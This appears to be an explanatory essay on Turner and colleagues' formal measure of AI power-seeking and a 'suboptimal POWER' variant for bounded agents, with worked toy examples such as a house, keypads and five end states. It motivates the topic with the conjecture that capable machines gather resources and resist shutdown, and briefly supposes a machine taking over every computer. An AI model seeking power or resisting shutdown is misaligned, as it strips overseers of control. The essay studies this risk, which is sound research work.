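# Measuring the power of a bounded agent by the policies it can execute

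## What is an agent's power, and why do optimal policies overstate it?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a chess program. An agent's power is its ability to achieve goals, and theorists often measure it by how well the agent could do at many different goals if it always acted in the best possible way. Researchers in AI safety use this measure to make precise an older conjecture that capable machines would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any task. But no real agent always acts in the best possible way, so the measure overstates an agent's power because it counts opportunities the agent would never find.

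Suppose someone has money for one scratch card in a shop that has a million, only one of which wins. Nothing physically prevents them from choosing the winning card, yet nobody would say they have the power to win. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case, involving a lottery ticket, as a problem for their own definition of power.

### States, actions and value

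Turner and colleagues describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's current action. For example, suppose a visitor stands in the hall of a small house. One door leads to the cellar and locks permanently behind anyone who goes through. A staircase leads to a landing, where the visitor can go into the studio or out onto the terrace, and must then stay in whichever place they choose.

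The five places are the *states*, and moves such as "take the stairs" are the *actions*. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. In this house every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1, but the model could also include a staircase on which people sometimes slip. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. The visitor has a choice only in the hall and on the landing, with two options in each, so there are four policies.

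The model represents a goal as a *reward function*, which gives every state a number that is higher the better the state serves the goal. Writing a goal this way does not assume that a trained machine wants reward. A visitor who cares only about painting might have a reward of 1 for the studio and 0 for everywhere else. Since rewards arrive over time, the model also has a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the future counts. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, so with γ = 1/2 a reward one step ahead counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps ahead counts a quarter as much.

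The *value* of a policy π at a state *s*, for a reward function *R*, is the expected total of discounted rewards when the agent starts at *s* and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2)+\dots\big],\qquad s_0=s.$$

The *optimal value*, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, is the highest value any policy achieves. Suppose the painter is in the hall and γ = 1/2. Under the best policy, the painter climbs the stairs, enters the studio two steps from now and collects 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which comes to 1/2. Under any policy of opening the cellar door, the painter collects nothing.

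### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues adopt the *dispositional* view of power, one of several in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. This fits ordinary speech fairly well. People call money power because it is useful for many purposes, and a person in restraints has little power because they can no longer achieve most goals. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, pointed out that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able" and the noun "power".

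Recent papers still use this view. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power roughly by the number of goals that the person can freely choose to reach. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney also explains why a theorist might want a measure that ignores the agent's actual goals, although people sometimes use "power" to mean the ability to get what one wants. A measure that depends on an agent's goals doesn't help predict what the agent will do when those goals are unknown.

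The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ captures how well an agent could achieve the single goal *R* from state *s*. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues average it over a *goal distribution* D, a probability distribution over reward functions. They then make two corrections and write the result in capitals, as POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

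The subtraction removes the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. Without this correction, a state that most goals rate highly would look powerful even if the agent could never leave it.

The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards. Without it, the total would tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because rewards further in the future count for more. The weights on the future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, sum to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the reciprocal makes POWER a weighted average of the reward per future step.

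Suppose the goal distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A visitor in the cellar collects the cellar's reward at every step, so the optimal value is R(cellar)/(1−γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves R(cellar) · γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1−γ)/γ, leaves R(cellar). This averages 1/2, so the cellar, like any dead end, has a POWER of 1/2.

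On the landing, the best policy goes to whichever of the studio and the terrace has the higher reward and stays there, so POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. Both draws fall below a number *x* with probability *x*². The maximum therefore has density 2*x*, and its mean is

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Neither answer depends on γ, and Turner and colleagues report the same two values for a small example of their own. With *n* lasting alternatives instead of two, the expected maximum is *n*/(*n*+1), so each extra alternative adds less than the one before. The second raises POWER by 1/6, and the tenth by less than 1/100.

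The 2/3 requires a choice that is free and permanent. Turner and colleagues also consider a state where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. POWER at that state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 and the agent cares only about the next step, to 7/12 when γ is near 1 and it weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. In the hall of the house, POWER rises with γ instead. With γ near 0, only the next room matters, and the visitor has two to choose from, so POWER is close to 2/3. With γ near 1, only the final place matters, and the visitor has three to choose from, so POWER is close to 3/4.

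All these figures depend on the goal distribution. A distribution that puts all its weight on being in the cellar gives the cellar the highest POWER in the house. When Turner presented the idea in a short talk in June 2020, posted under the name TurnTrout, a listener objected that power appears only under a rather specific distribution over goals. Turner answered that independent and identical draws treat all states alike, which gives a neutral starting point for an environment with finitely many states. That seems a fair reply for the house, but it is harder to apply to the world at large, which has no agreed list of states.

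Turner and colleagues use POWER to define power-seeking. An action seeks POWER relative to another action if it leads to higher expected POWER, which is the average POWER of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In the hall, taking the stairs leads to a POWER of 2/3 and opening the cellar door leads to 1/2, so taking the stairs seeks POWER relative to opening the cellar door. The definition only compares actions and sets no threshold above which an action is power-seeking in itself.

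The definition does not imply that seeking power is optimal. On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on earth except one spot, and who could spend a step upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds a little power, but for most destinations leaving at once is better. The paper calculates an exact case, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for the rest. Theorems about when optimal agents tend to seek power need further assumptions about the environment.

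### What the maximum lets in

POWER overstates a bounded agent's power because it uses the optimal value $V^*_R$, which is a maximum over every policy. This includes policies that no agent could ever choose, since the maximum doesn't depend on how an agent might come to choose a policy.

To apply the formula to the scratch cards, treat the shop counter as a state with a million actions, one of which leads to a permanent state "won" and all the others to a permanent state "lost". Under uniform rewards, POWER at the counter is 2/3, the same as if there were only two actions, one leading to each state. Adding a billion more losing cards would not change it. But a buyer who picks blindly ends up in "lost" almost every time, whatever the goal, and averages 1/2, the same score as a dead end. Turner and colleagues do not work through this example, but it follows directly from their definition.

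If a lottery company instead draws the number after selling the tickets, the randomness is in the transition function. Every ticket has the same one-in-a-million chance, so an optimal policy wins no more often than any other, and POWER is correctly 1/2. Optimal value accounts for randomness but not for the agent's ignorance. One of the scratch cards already has the prize under its coating, so the policy "buy that one" exists and wins with certainty, even though the agent doesn't know which one it is.

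Turner's 2020 talk gives another example, in which a prisoner faces a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Turner argued that the prisoner's average optimal value is probably still quite high, because human brains aren't secure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone who saw it. The optimal policy for nearly every goal would then begin with those twitches and pursue the goal once the soldiers were incapacitated.

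Readers of the transcript disagreed about whether such movements exist. One answered "What?", another cited epilepsy as evidence that the mere sight of something can disable a brain, and a third found the idea plausible but would not call it probable. The premise is speculative, and someone who rejects it can reject Turner's verdict on this particular prisoner. But whether the prisoner's POWER is high or low depends on an open question in neuroscience, even though the answer doesn't affect the prisoner's actual prospects, since nobody in that position could work out the movements in time.

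A keypad example makes the same point without speculation. Suppose the house also has a strongroom with two exits, each locked with its own ten-digit code and leading to a different room where the visitor could stay for good. Typing a code counts as one action. The visitor can stay in the strongroom or leave by either exit, which makes three lasting alternatives and a POWER of 3/4. This is higher than the POWER of the landing, which has two open doors, so the definition classes walking into the strongroom as power-seeking. But a visitor without the codes would be in much the same position as one in the cellar, which is worse than being on the landing. POWER therefore ranks the two states in the wrong order, which it wouldn't do if it overstated every state's power by the same amount.

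One of the paper's general results has equally odd consequences. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. Suppose a prison cell has a door that opens with a ten-digit code, and the prisoner could also walk back in. With γ = 0.99, the cell and the corridor outside have POWER within 0.01 of each other. The theorem is correct, and the result is sensible for a prisoner who knows the code, since the door hardly constrains him, but it is absurd for anyone who doesn't know the code.

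A partial remedy is to model the agent's uncertainty by scoring each policy by its average over all the arrangements of cards, or all the codes, that the agent considers possible. This works for the shop and the keypads. Tarsney's framework can accommodate this, because he represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and the chance events can stand for the agent's uncertainty. But he still assumes that the agent picks the best of all the strategies in the tree, an assumption he calls "undeniably a substantive" one.

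Chess shows the problem with that assumption. Both players can see the board and know the rules, so neither lacks information about the position. In the AXRP interview, Turner considered two players who are both bad at the game. Against such a weak opponent, each has some line of play that would certainly win, so each counts as having the power to win. Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. In these games, the players' powers add up to at least that constant, and they equal it only when every player is already responding to the others as well as possible. The total therefore shrinks as the players improve. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, summed it up: "Everyone's really powerful as long as everyone's really bad at stuff." This is mathematically unobjectionable but plainly wrong as an account of what two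 weak players can do.

Part of the explanation is that the word "can" has two senses. A person can hit the bullseye in the first sense if nothing about the arm, the dart or the board rules it out, and in the second only if they would usually succeed when they tried. POWER uses the first sense, because it depends on which futures the environment permits. Its formula includes a state, a discount rate and a goal distribution, but nothing about the agent, so a grandmaster and a beginner playing the same opponent from the same position have the same POWER.

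Leaving the agent out is defensible. POWER is an upper limit, because no agent at a given state can average more, and one can calculate it from the environment without knowing how any particular agent thinks. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and they observe that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, aim to push learned policies toward the optimum. They also concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. How far POWER exceeds an agent's actual power depends on how hard the best policies are to find, and in the strongroom they are very hard to find.

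### Bounded agents

A *bounded agent* has limited knowledge, computation, memory and time, and in general can neither find nor carry out the best policy for an arbitrary goal. Every person and every machine is a bounded agent. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "bounded rationality". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies it to present-day software agents, which must find a course of action that looks adequate given their knowledge and resources. They must also decide how much computation, money or human attention to use in making that choice.

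Lifting one of these limits may leave the others in place. The card buyer and the prisoner lack knowledge, and a single hint would be enough for either of them. Chess players lack computation. The number of policies in a Markov decision process is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so with four actions there are about a million policies for ten states and more than 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. Good algorithms do not try policies one by one, but the standard exact methods still have to work through the states, and chess has far too many positions for that. Memory is also a limit, since a rule with a separate entry for every chess position would not fit in any computer, even if someone supplied the complete rule.

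A prisoner who typed one code a second would need about 317 years to try all ten billion. Time can also run out in more ordinary situations. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* points out that it is not much use to spend ten minutes working out what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

In very simple cases, optimal policies don't overstate an agent's power. *Boundedly rational agents*, a short reference article, states that bounded agents cannot reach a literal maximum of expected utility except in such cases. The house before the strongroom is added is one example. It has four policies, and anyone who has seen the floor plan can find the best one for any goal, so POWER describes that visitor's abilities correctly.

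*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines boundedness by results instead of resources. It calls an agent bounded if, for each goal up to a given depth, the agent's success falls short of an optimal agent's by no more than a given failure rate. This definition is convenient for proofs because it assumes nothing about how the agent reasons. But it still compares the agent with an optimal one and doesn't explain the shortfall, whereas a definition by resources can explain why the card buyer fails and what would help.

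Heitzig and Potham build such limits into the measure of power itself. They assume that a person cannot reach a goal with the highest possible probability, for reasons that include missing information, limited cognition and imperfect execution of actions. Imperfect execution is the easiest to add to the original formula, because the transition function can account for a shaky hand as well as the slippery stairs. Limited cognition does not fit into a formula that takes the maximum over all policies. Turner and colleagues therefore change the maximum in their *suboptimal POWER*, which scores an agent by the policies it would actually follow.

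## How is power defined for an agent that cannot find the best policy?

Suboptimal POWER adds a function that Turner and colleagues call *pol*. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best policy the agent knows about. For a visitor on the landing who cares only about painting, *pol* returns a policy of going into the studio. For the same visitor in the strongroom, with a goal that only a room behind a keypad can satisfy, *pol* returns whatever the visitor would actually do there, such as typing a random code. *Pol* accounts for everything about the agent that the POWER formula leaves out, including its knowledge and planning skill.

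### The definition term by term

The definition, numbered C.1 in the paper's appendix, is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\substack{R\sim\mathcal D,\\ a\sim\text{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\\ s'\sim T(s,a)}}\Big[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\Big].$$

The lines under the expectation sign describe a procedure. A goal *R* is drawn from the goal distribution D. Given *R* and γ, pol returns a policy, which chooses an action *a* in the starting state *s*. The environment's transition function *T* then gives the next state *s′*. The bracket holds the normalised value of continuing with the same policy from *s′*, and the expectation averages this value over goals and any randomness in the policy or the environment.

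Counting from *s′* excludes the reward of the agent's current state, as subtracting *R*(*s*) does in POWER. The factor 1−γ* again turns a total into a weighted average per step. The limit matters only at γ = 1, where the total can be infinite and the factor is zero. As γ* approaches 1, their product converges to the long-run average reward per step. If the agent ends up in a permanent state, this average is that state's reward, and the rewards of earlier states don't affect it. The policy stays fixed as γ* changes, because the agent has already chosen it for γ.

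The formula uses the true transition function, whatever the agent believes. A visitor who is convinced that the cellar door leads to the studio still ends up in the cellar and gets the cellar's score. One commenter on the 2020 talk that TurnTrout posted suggested a subjective alternative for the related purpose of limiting how much power a machine can gain through its actions. It would judge an action by how well the agent itself expects to do at many goals afterwards. The commenter proposed using the agent's expectations to resolve the paradoxes of self-reference that arise if an action is judged by how well the agent itself would do. Definition C.1 avoids these paradoxes because the person measuring power supplies pol from outside.

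The function pol returns a *stationary* policy, one that chooses, possibly at random, based only on the current state. An agent that learns partway through a task does not fit this description unless the states also record what it has learned. The definition puts no restriction on pol, so the policies it returns need not be sensible. For example, a visitor on the landing who always enters the room they like less averages 1/3, the expected minimum of two uniform draws, which is less than the 1/2 averaged by a visitor locked in the cellar.

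### The shortfall

Suboptimal POWER can be rearranged into the same form as POWER. Any policy's value at *s* is the reward there plus γ times the expected value at the next state:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi}_R(s',\gamma)\big].$$

Solving for the expected value at *s′* and multiplying by 1−γ gives, for γ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^{\text{pol}}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

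where $V^{\text{pol}}_R$ is short for the value of the policy pol(*R*, γ). This is the POWER formula with $V^{\text{pol}}_R$ in place of $V^*_R$. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the two values are equal and suboptimal POWER is simply POWER, as Turner and colleagues point out.

The *shortfall* is what the agent loses by not acting optimally, measured as POWER minus suboptimal POWER at the same state. In the subtraction, *R*(*s*) cancels:

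$$\text{shortfall}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-V^{\text{pol}}_R(s,\gamma)\big].$$

The shortfall is never negative. For each goal, $V^*_R$ is the highest value any policy achieves, so the bracket is zero or more, and so is its average. Allowing policies that randomise doesn't change this, because in a Markov decision process no random policy beats the best deterministic one. The inequality also holds in the limit at γ = 1. The shortfall is zero exactly when pol does as well as possible from *s* for every goal, except possibly for a set of goals with probability zero.

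In the strongroom, staying put is the only lasting alternative the visitor knows how to secure, so suboptimal POWER is 1/2, plus a negligible amount for lucky guesses at the codes. POWER there was 3/4, so the shortfall is 1/4. On the landing, the visitor can use both doors, so the shortfall is zero and suboptimal POWER is 2/3. The landing now correctly ranks above the strongroom.

### Five end states

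Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that contains opportunities nobody could find by searching. In every state the agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of them lead to a left junction and half to a right junction. At the left junction, half lead to an end state A and half to an end state B. At the right junction, one action leads to C, another leads to D, and the rest lead to E. The agent stays in whichever of these five end states it reaches.

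The agent begins with no information. It can try actions in a simulator and see where they lead, but it cannot read the simulator's code. It will probably soon find both junctions and A, B and E, but it has practically no chance of finding C or D. Even a trillion tries a second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10²⁹, a tiny fraction of the number of actions.

With γ = 1 and each state's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the scores are as follows.

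| What the agent knows | Start | Left junction | Right junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach A, B and E | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five end states | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that acts at random from the start ends up in A a quarter of the time, in B a quarter of the time, and in E almost all the rest. These proportions don't depend on its goal. Each end state's reward averages 1/2 over goals, so the agent's reward also averages 1/2, as it would with any other fixed proportions.

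The partly informed agent goes to whichever of A, B and E has the highest reward, and the fully informed agent picks the best of all five. The expected maximum of *n* uniform draws is *n*/(*n*+1), so the two agents average 3/4 and 5/6, respectively. The fully informed agent's policies are optimal, so 5/6 is also the POWER of the start state. The random agent falls short of this by 1/3 and the partly informed agent by 1/12. Turner and colleagues state the results for the start state as expected maxima, for any distribution that draws rewards independently and identically. The fractions here are for the uniform distribution.

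The two definitions rank the junctions in opposite order. From the left junction, the partly informed agent can choose between A and B, so it scores 2/3. From the right junction it can only get to E, so it scores 1/2. The fully informed agent has the same two choices on the left but three on the right, so it scores 2/3 and 3/4. Turner and colleagues define seeking suboptimal POWER in the same way as seeking POWER, by comparing the average scores of the states that two actions lead to. The partly informed agent therefore seeks suboptimal POWER by going left, while the original definition classes going right as power-seeking. Neither classification determines which way the agent will go for a given goal.

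The reversal doesn't require γ = 1. Each junction leads straight to a permanent state, so the four junction scores in the last two rows are the same at every discount rate. The score at the start does depend on γ. When γ is near 0, only the next state's reward matters, so the agent picks the junction with the higher reward and averages about 2/3, whether or not it knows the way to C and D.

POWER is higher at the right junction than at the left by 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. The order reverses only if the shortfall on the right exceeds the shortfall on the left by more than 1/12. For the partly informed agent, the shortfalls are 1/4 on the right and 0 on the left, so the order reverses. If both shortfalls were 1/4, the order would not change. POWER can therefore rank options correctly even for an agent that is far from optimal, provided that the agent's shortfall is about the same for every option.

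Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a general version for nearly optimal agents. A policy is *ε-optimal* if, in every state, it loses at most ε per step on average compared with the best policy. If pol returns an ε-optimal policy for every goal, the shortfall is at most ε at every state. So when one action leads to strictly more POWER than another, the ranking is the same for every ε-optimal agent if ε is small enough. In the five-state environment, any ε below 1/12 is small enough.

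But Turner warns that the required ε may be extremely small and doubts that the results have much practical interest. Requiring ε-optimality is also stricter than requiring a small average shortfall across goals. When D has a reward of 1 and the other end states have 0, the partly informed agent at the right junction gets no reward, so it is not ε-optimal for any ε below 1. Its average shortfall there is still only 1/4, because for many goals C and D are not much better than E.

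### Estimating suboptimal POWER

Turner and colleagues point to code that calculates POWER exactly in small environments without randomness. For larger ones, the definition of suboptimal POWER suggests an ordinary sampling procedure, although they do not spell it out:

1. Draw *n* goals at random from the goal distribution.
2. For each goal, obtain the policy that the agent would follow.
3. Start the agent in state *s*, run the policy, and add up the rewards from the next step onward, multiplying the reward *t* steps ahead by (1−γ)γ^(*t*−1).
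4. Average the *n* totals, and report the average with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the totals divided by √*n*.

A real run has to stop after a finite number of steps, *H*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping lowers the result by at most γ^*H*, so with γ = 0.99 a run of 459 steps is accurate to within 0.01. With γ = 1 the weights in step 3 are all zero, so the experimenter has to use the average reward per step over a long run instead.

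On the landing, the better of the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.24. A hundred goals give a standard error of about 0.024, and a 95% confidence interval of ±0.01 requires about 2,100 goals. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1/2, so about 9,600 goals are enough for that precision, however many states the environment has. Drawing new goals is more useful than running the same policy repeatedly for one goal, which only averages out the random variation within that goal.

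An experimenter could test whether the partly informed agent has more power at the left junction than at the right by giving it the same 100 goals at each. The expected difference is 1/6, about 4.5 times its standard error of 0.037. The agent has to start every run with the same knowledge, because if it keeps what it learned from earlier goals, pol changes during the measurement and the average doesn't describe any single agent.

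The procedure doesn't require knowing the best policy, which is an advantage over POWER in any environment too large to solve. However, it cannot give the shortfall, because calculating that requires the optimal values. If someone finds better policies for some of the goals, the improvement gives an estimated lower limit on the shortfall.

Step 2 is the difficult one because it works only if we can give the agent an arbitrary goal and see what it would do.

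### Agents with no place to put a goal

Daniel Filan raised this problem after the 2020 talk, in which Turner described an agent as a learning algorithm that takes a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. (In Definition C.1 the history is no longer a separate input, but it shapes pol, which improves as the agent learns.) Filan agreed that this description suits algorithms such as Q-learning and PPO, two standard methods of training by reward, but said that a trained system is usually the output of such an algorithm. An agent that has learned to play an Atari video game just plays it. Its neural network may contain a goal, and changing some bits might redirect the agent, but nobody can see where the goal is or how to replace it.

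Turner replied that the division into a goal and everything else is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, even if no one could cleanly divide a person that way. He called it a conceptual tool for now, and agreed that anyone implementing the measure would have to worry about Filan's problem. The reply works better for people than for the Atari agent, because a person can take on a new task when asked, so it makes sense to ask how well they would do at it.

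If we apply the definition to a machine with a single fixed policy, pol has to return that policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues' argument about the random agent then applies unchanged. They make it only for the random policy, but it requires only that pol ignore its input. The policy visits states in proportions that don't depend on the goal, so when every state's reward averages 1/2, the total does too. This holds at every state of every environment, so a superb Atari player gets the same power score as a random one.

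That is defensible if power means the ability to achieve a *range* of goals, since this machine can't be put to any other use. But the score would still be 1/2 if the machine's one policy were to take over every computer on earth. Anyone worried about what such a machine will do with its existing goal needs a different measure.

Another option is to treat the whole training process as pol. For each goal, the developers train a new system with that reward function, and pol returns the resulting policy. Every input now affects the policy returned, and the measure is well defined. But the power it describes belongs to the learning algorithm and whoever can run it, and no single trained system has it. Estimation would also take a lot of compute, since a sample of 2,100 goals would require 2,100 training runs.

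### Agents that accept goals

Some trained systems take a goal as input. A *goal-conditioned* agent receives a description of a target state and tries to reach it. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, a single system takes a reward function and returns a policy for it with little or no further training. Researchers call such systems behaviour foundation models, and they come close to implementing pol literally.

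*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design. During training the system interacts with its environment without any reward. It learns to describe each state *s* by a short list of numbers, the features φ(*s*). It also learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector *z* of weights, where $\pi_z$ aims to be optimal for the reward function

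$$r_z(s)=\varphi(s)^{\top}z.$$

For each of these policies, the system learns to predict how often the agent will visit each state, and it can calculate the policy's value from these predictions. When a user supplies a new reward function *R*, the system uses linear regression to find the *z* that best fits the rewards of a sample of states, then runs $\pi_z$. So pol(*R*) is the policy whose reward function most closely resembles *R*. Drawing 2,100 goals now requires 2,100 regressions instead of 2,100 training runs, although the experimenter still has to run the policies.

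If some *z* reproduces *R* exactly, the regression finds it and the resulting policy is optimal, as *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains. This assumes perfect training, so that each $\pi_z$ is optimal for its own reward. If no *z* reproduces *R* exactly, the agent pursues an approximation of its goal and may fall short of the best policy.

For example, suppose such an agent is on the landing but has learned identical features for the studio and the terrace. Every $r_z$ then gives the two rooms the same reward, so whatever the user asks for, the regression fits a compromise and the agent's choice of room doesn't depend on which is better. The agent scores 1/2, with a shortfall of 1/6, even though it can walk through either door. A lack of knowledge about the doors would produce the same score, but this agent fails because it cannot represent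 the difference between two goals.

A system can accept both target states and reward functions as goals. According to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), the same trained policy can take a vector *z* that points from the current state's features toward those of a target state, or one fitted by regression to an arbitrary reward. A purely goal-conditioned agent accepts only target states, so it cannot be given a goal such as "spend half your time in each room". The goal distribution used to measure its power must contain only goals it can accept.

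In the five-state environment, one could pick an end state at random as the target and give a reward of 1 for being there. Suboptimal POWER at γ = 1 is then the average success rate. From the start, the random agent scores 1/5, the partly informed agent 3/5 and the fully informed agent 1. The reversal remains, since the partly informed agent scores higher at the left junction (2/5) than at the right (1/5), while the fully informed agent scores higher at the right (3/5) than at the left (2/5).

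Definition C.1 also assumes that the agent is given the whole reward function and doesn't have to learn it. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that existing zero-shot methods make a similar assumption, because they need a ready-made set of states labelled with their rewards. In practice, the agent may be able to learn about the reward only by acting. The paper proposes letting the agent try out its own policies, while a separate algorithm uses the rewards received so far to choose which policy to run next, until it converges on the best one.

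*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) reports that a method of this kind identified and optimised an unfamiliar reward function in a handful of episodes on standard tests. The method tracks uncertainty about the reward and uses it to guide the agent's exploration.

Someone measuring power has to decide whether these episodes are part of the test or preparation for it. If the agent may practise and then return to its starting state, practice is part of how pol arrives at a policy. If it gets only one run, exploration can permanently limit the reward it can get. An agent in the hall of the house that opens the cellar door to check for reward will spend the rest of the run in the cellar. Its suboptimal POWER would be lower with only one run, although the trained system is the same.

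### Choosing the goals to average over

Suboptimal POWER, like POWER, depends on a distribution over goals. Oliver Habryka objected to this dependence after the 2020 talk. He gave the example of a sample of strange utility functions that strongly favour being unable to do things. An agent with these goals would care about shutting itself off, and states that most people would call powerless would get the highest scores. Turner answered that independent and identical draws treat all states alike, but he acknowledged at the time that he had no equally neutral distribution to offer over the infinitely many possible utility functions.

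Even with finitely many states, the neutrality depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the modeller splits E into a hundred states and lets the partly informed agent choose freely among them. The agent's score at the right junction rises from 1/2 to 100/101, and the reversal disappears. The new score is better if the differences between the hundred states matter to the goals the agent might have, but we can't determine whether those differences matter by treating all states alike.

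Turner and colleagues later gave a stronger reply. They agree that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution", but they take any distribution and consider every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. The five-state environment has eight states once the start and the junctions are counted, so there are eight ways to give one state a reward of 1 and the rest 0. For the fully informed agent at γ = 1, the right junction scores higher in three of these (when the reward is at C, D or E), the left junction scores higher in two, and they tie in the other three. Turner and colleagues prove that at every discount rate, and for any distribution with bounded rewards, the right junction has more POWER in at least as many rearrangements as the left. Habryka's strange goals are possible, but at least as many rearrangements favour the state with more options.

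The same theorem supports the partly informed agent's preference for the left junction. This agent behaves just like an optimal agent in a smaller environment where no actions lead to C or D, and the left junction has more options there. If only one state is rewarded, the left junction scores higher when the reward is at A or B, the right junction scores higher when it is at E, and the two tie in the other five cases.

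Turner and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reply. It gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but some may be more likely goals than others. Designers of AI systems, for instance, usually try to specify a good reward function. The argument also requires the agent to be equally competent after the rewards are rearranged, which a bounded agent may not be. For example, an agent might always go to A from the left junction and to E from the right, whatever its goal. With one rewarded state, each junction then scores higher in exactly one arrangement, so the left junction's extra exit does not give it a majority.

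A small change in the goal distribution can change POWER only slightly. Turner proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching to another distribution changes POWER by no more than the *total variation distance* between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of goals. The proof uses only the fact that the normalised value for each goal lies between 0 and 1, which also holds for a bounded agent's policies, so the result extends to suboptimal POWER. The partly informed agent's scores at the two junctions differ by 1/6, and each can change by at most the distance, so the left junction still scores higher under any distribution within 1/12 of the uniform one. The bound is too weak to address Habryka's example, whose distribution is almost as far from uniform as possible.

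POWER scores also depend on the units of reward. Turner shows that multiplying every reward by a positive number *m* and adding *b* turns a POWER of *p* into *mp* + *b*, so a score of 3/4 means little without the reward scale. For suboptimal POWER, this rule holds only if the agent makes the same choices after the rewards are rescaled. It would fail for an agent that thinks longer about goals with larger rewards.

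A second result of Turner's does not hold for bounded agents. It limits the change in POWER by how far the rewards have to move to turn one distribution into the other (their *Wasserstein distance*). If every reward shifts by a tiny amount, POWER also changes only slightly, because an optimal agent can keep its old policy and lose very little. A bounded agent might respond to the same shift by switching to a much worse policy. Suppose a visitor on the landing chooses well when the studio's reward is at most 0.5 and badly when it is higher. If the terrace has no reward, raising the studio's reward from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the visitor's score from 0.50 to 0, while POWER rises by 0.01.

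## Which policies count as ones the agent can execute?

Suboptimal POWER takes *pol* as given. It scores an agent by the policies the agent would follow, without explaining why it wouldn't follow better ones. Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, asked Turner how to tell which policies are attainable, and Turner had no clear answer. This is hard partly because an agent can miss a good policy for two unrelated reasons. It may be unable to carry the policy out even with complete instructions, or it may not know that it should follow it.

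### Carrying out a policy and selecting it

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and allows only one attempt. The agent can type any of the 10,000 possible codes, so typing each one is a policy in its *repertoire*, the set of policies it could carry out if someone told it which to follow. But the agent doesn't know the right code, and if all codes are equally likely, it opens the safe with probability 1/10,000 whatever it types.

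If "open" and "shut" each have a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER in front of the safe is 2/3, as on the landing with its two doors. An agent that prefers the safe shut can leave the keypad alone and averages 2/3. An agent that prefers the safe open nearly always gets the lower reward, which averages 1/3. Suboptimal POWER is therefore 1/2, plus 1/60,000 for lucky guesses.

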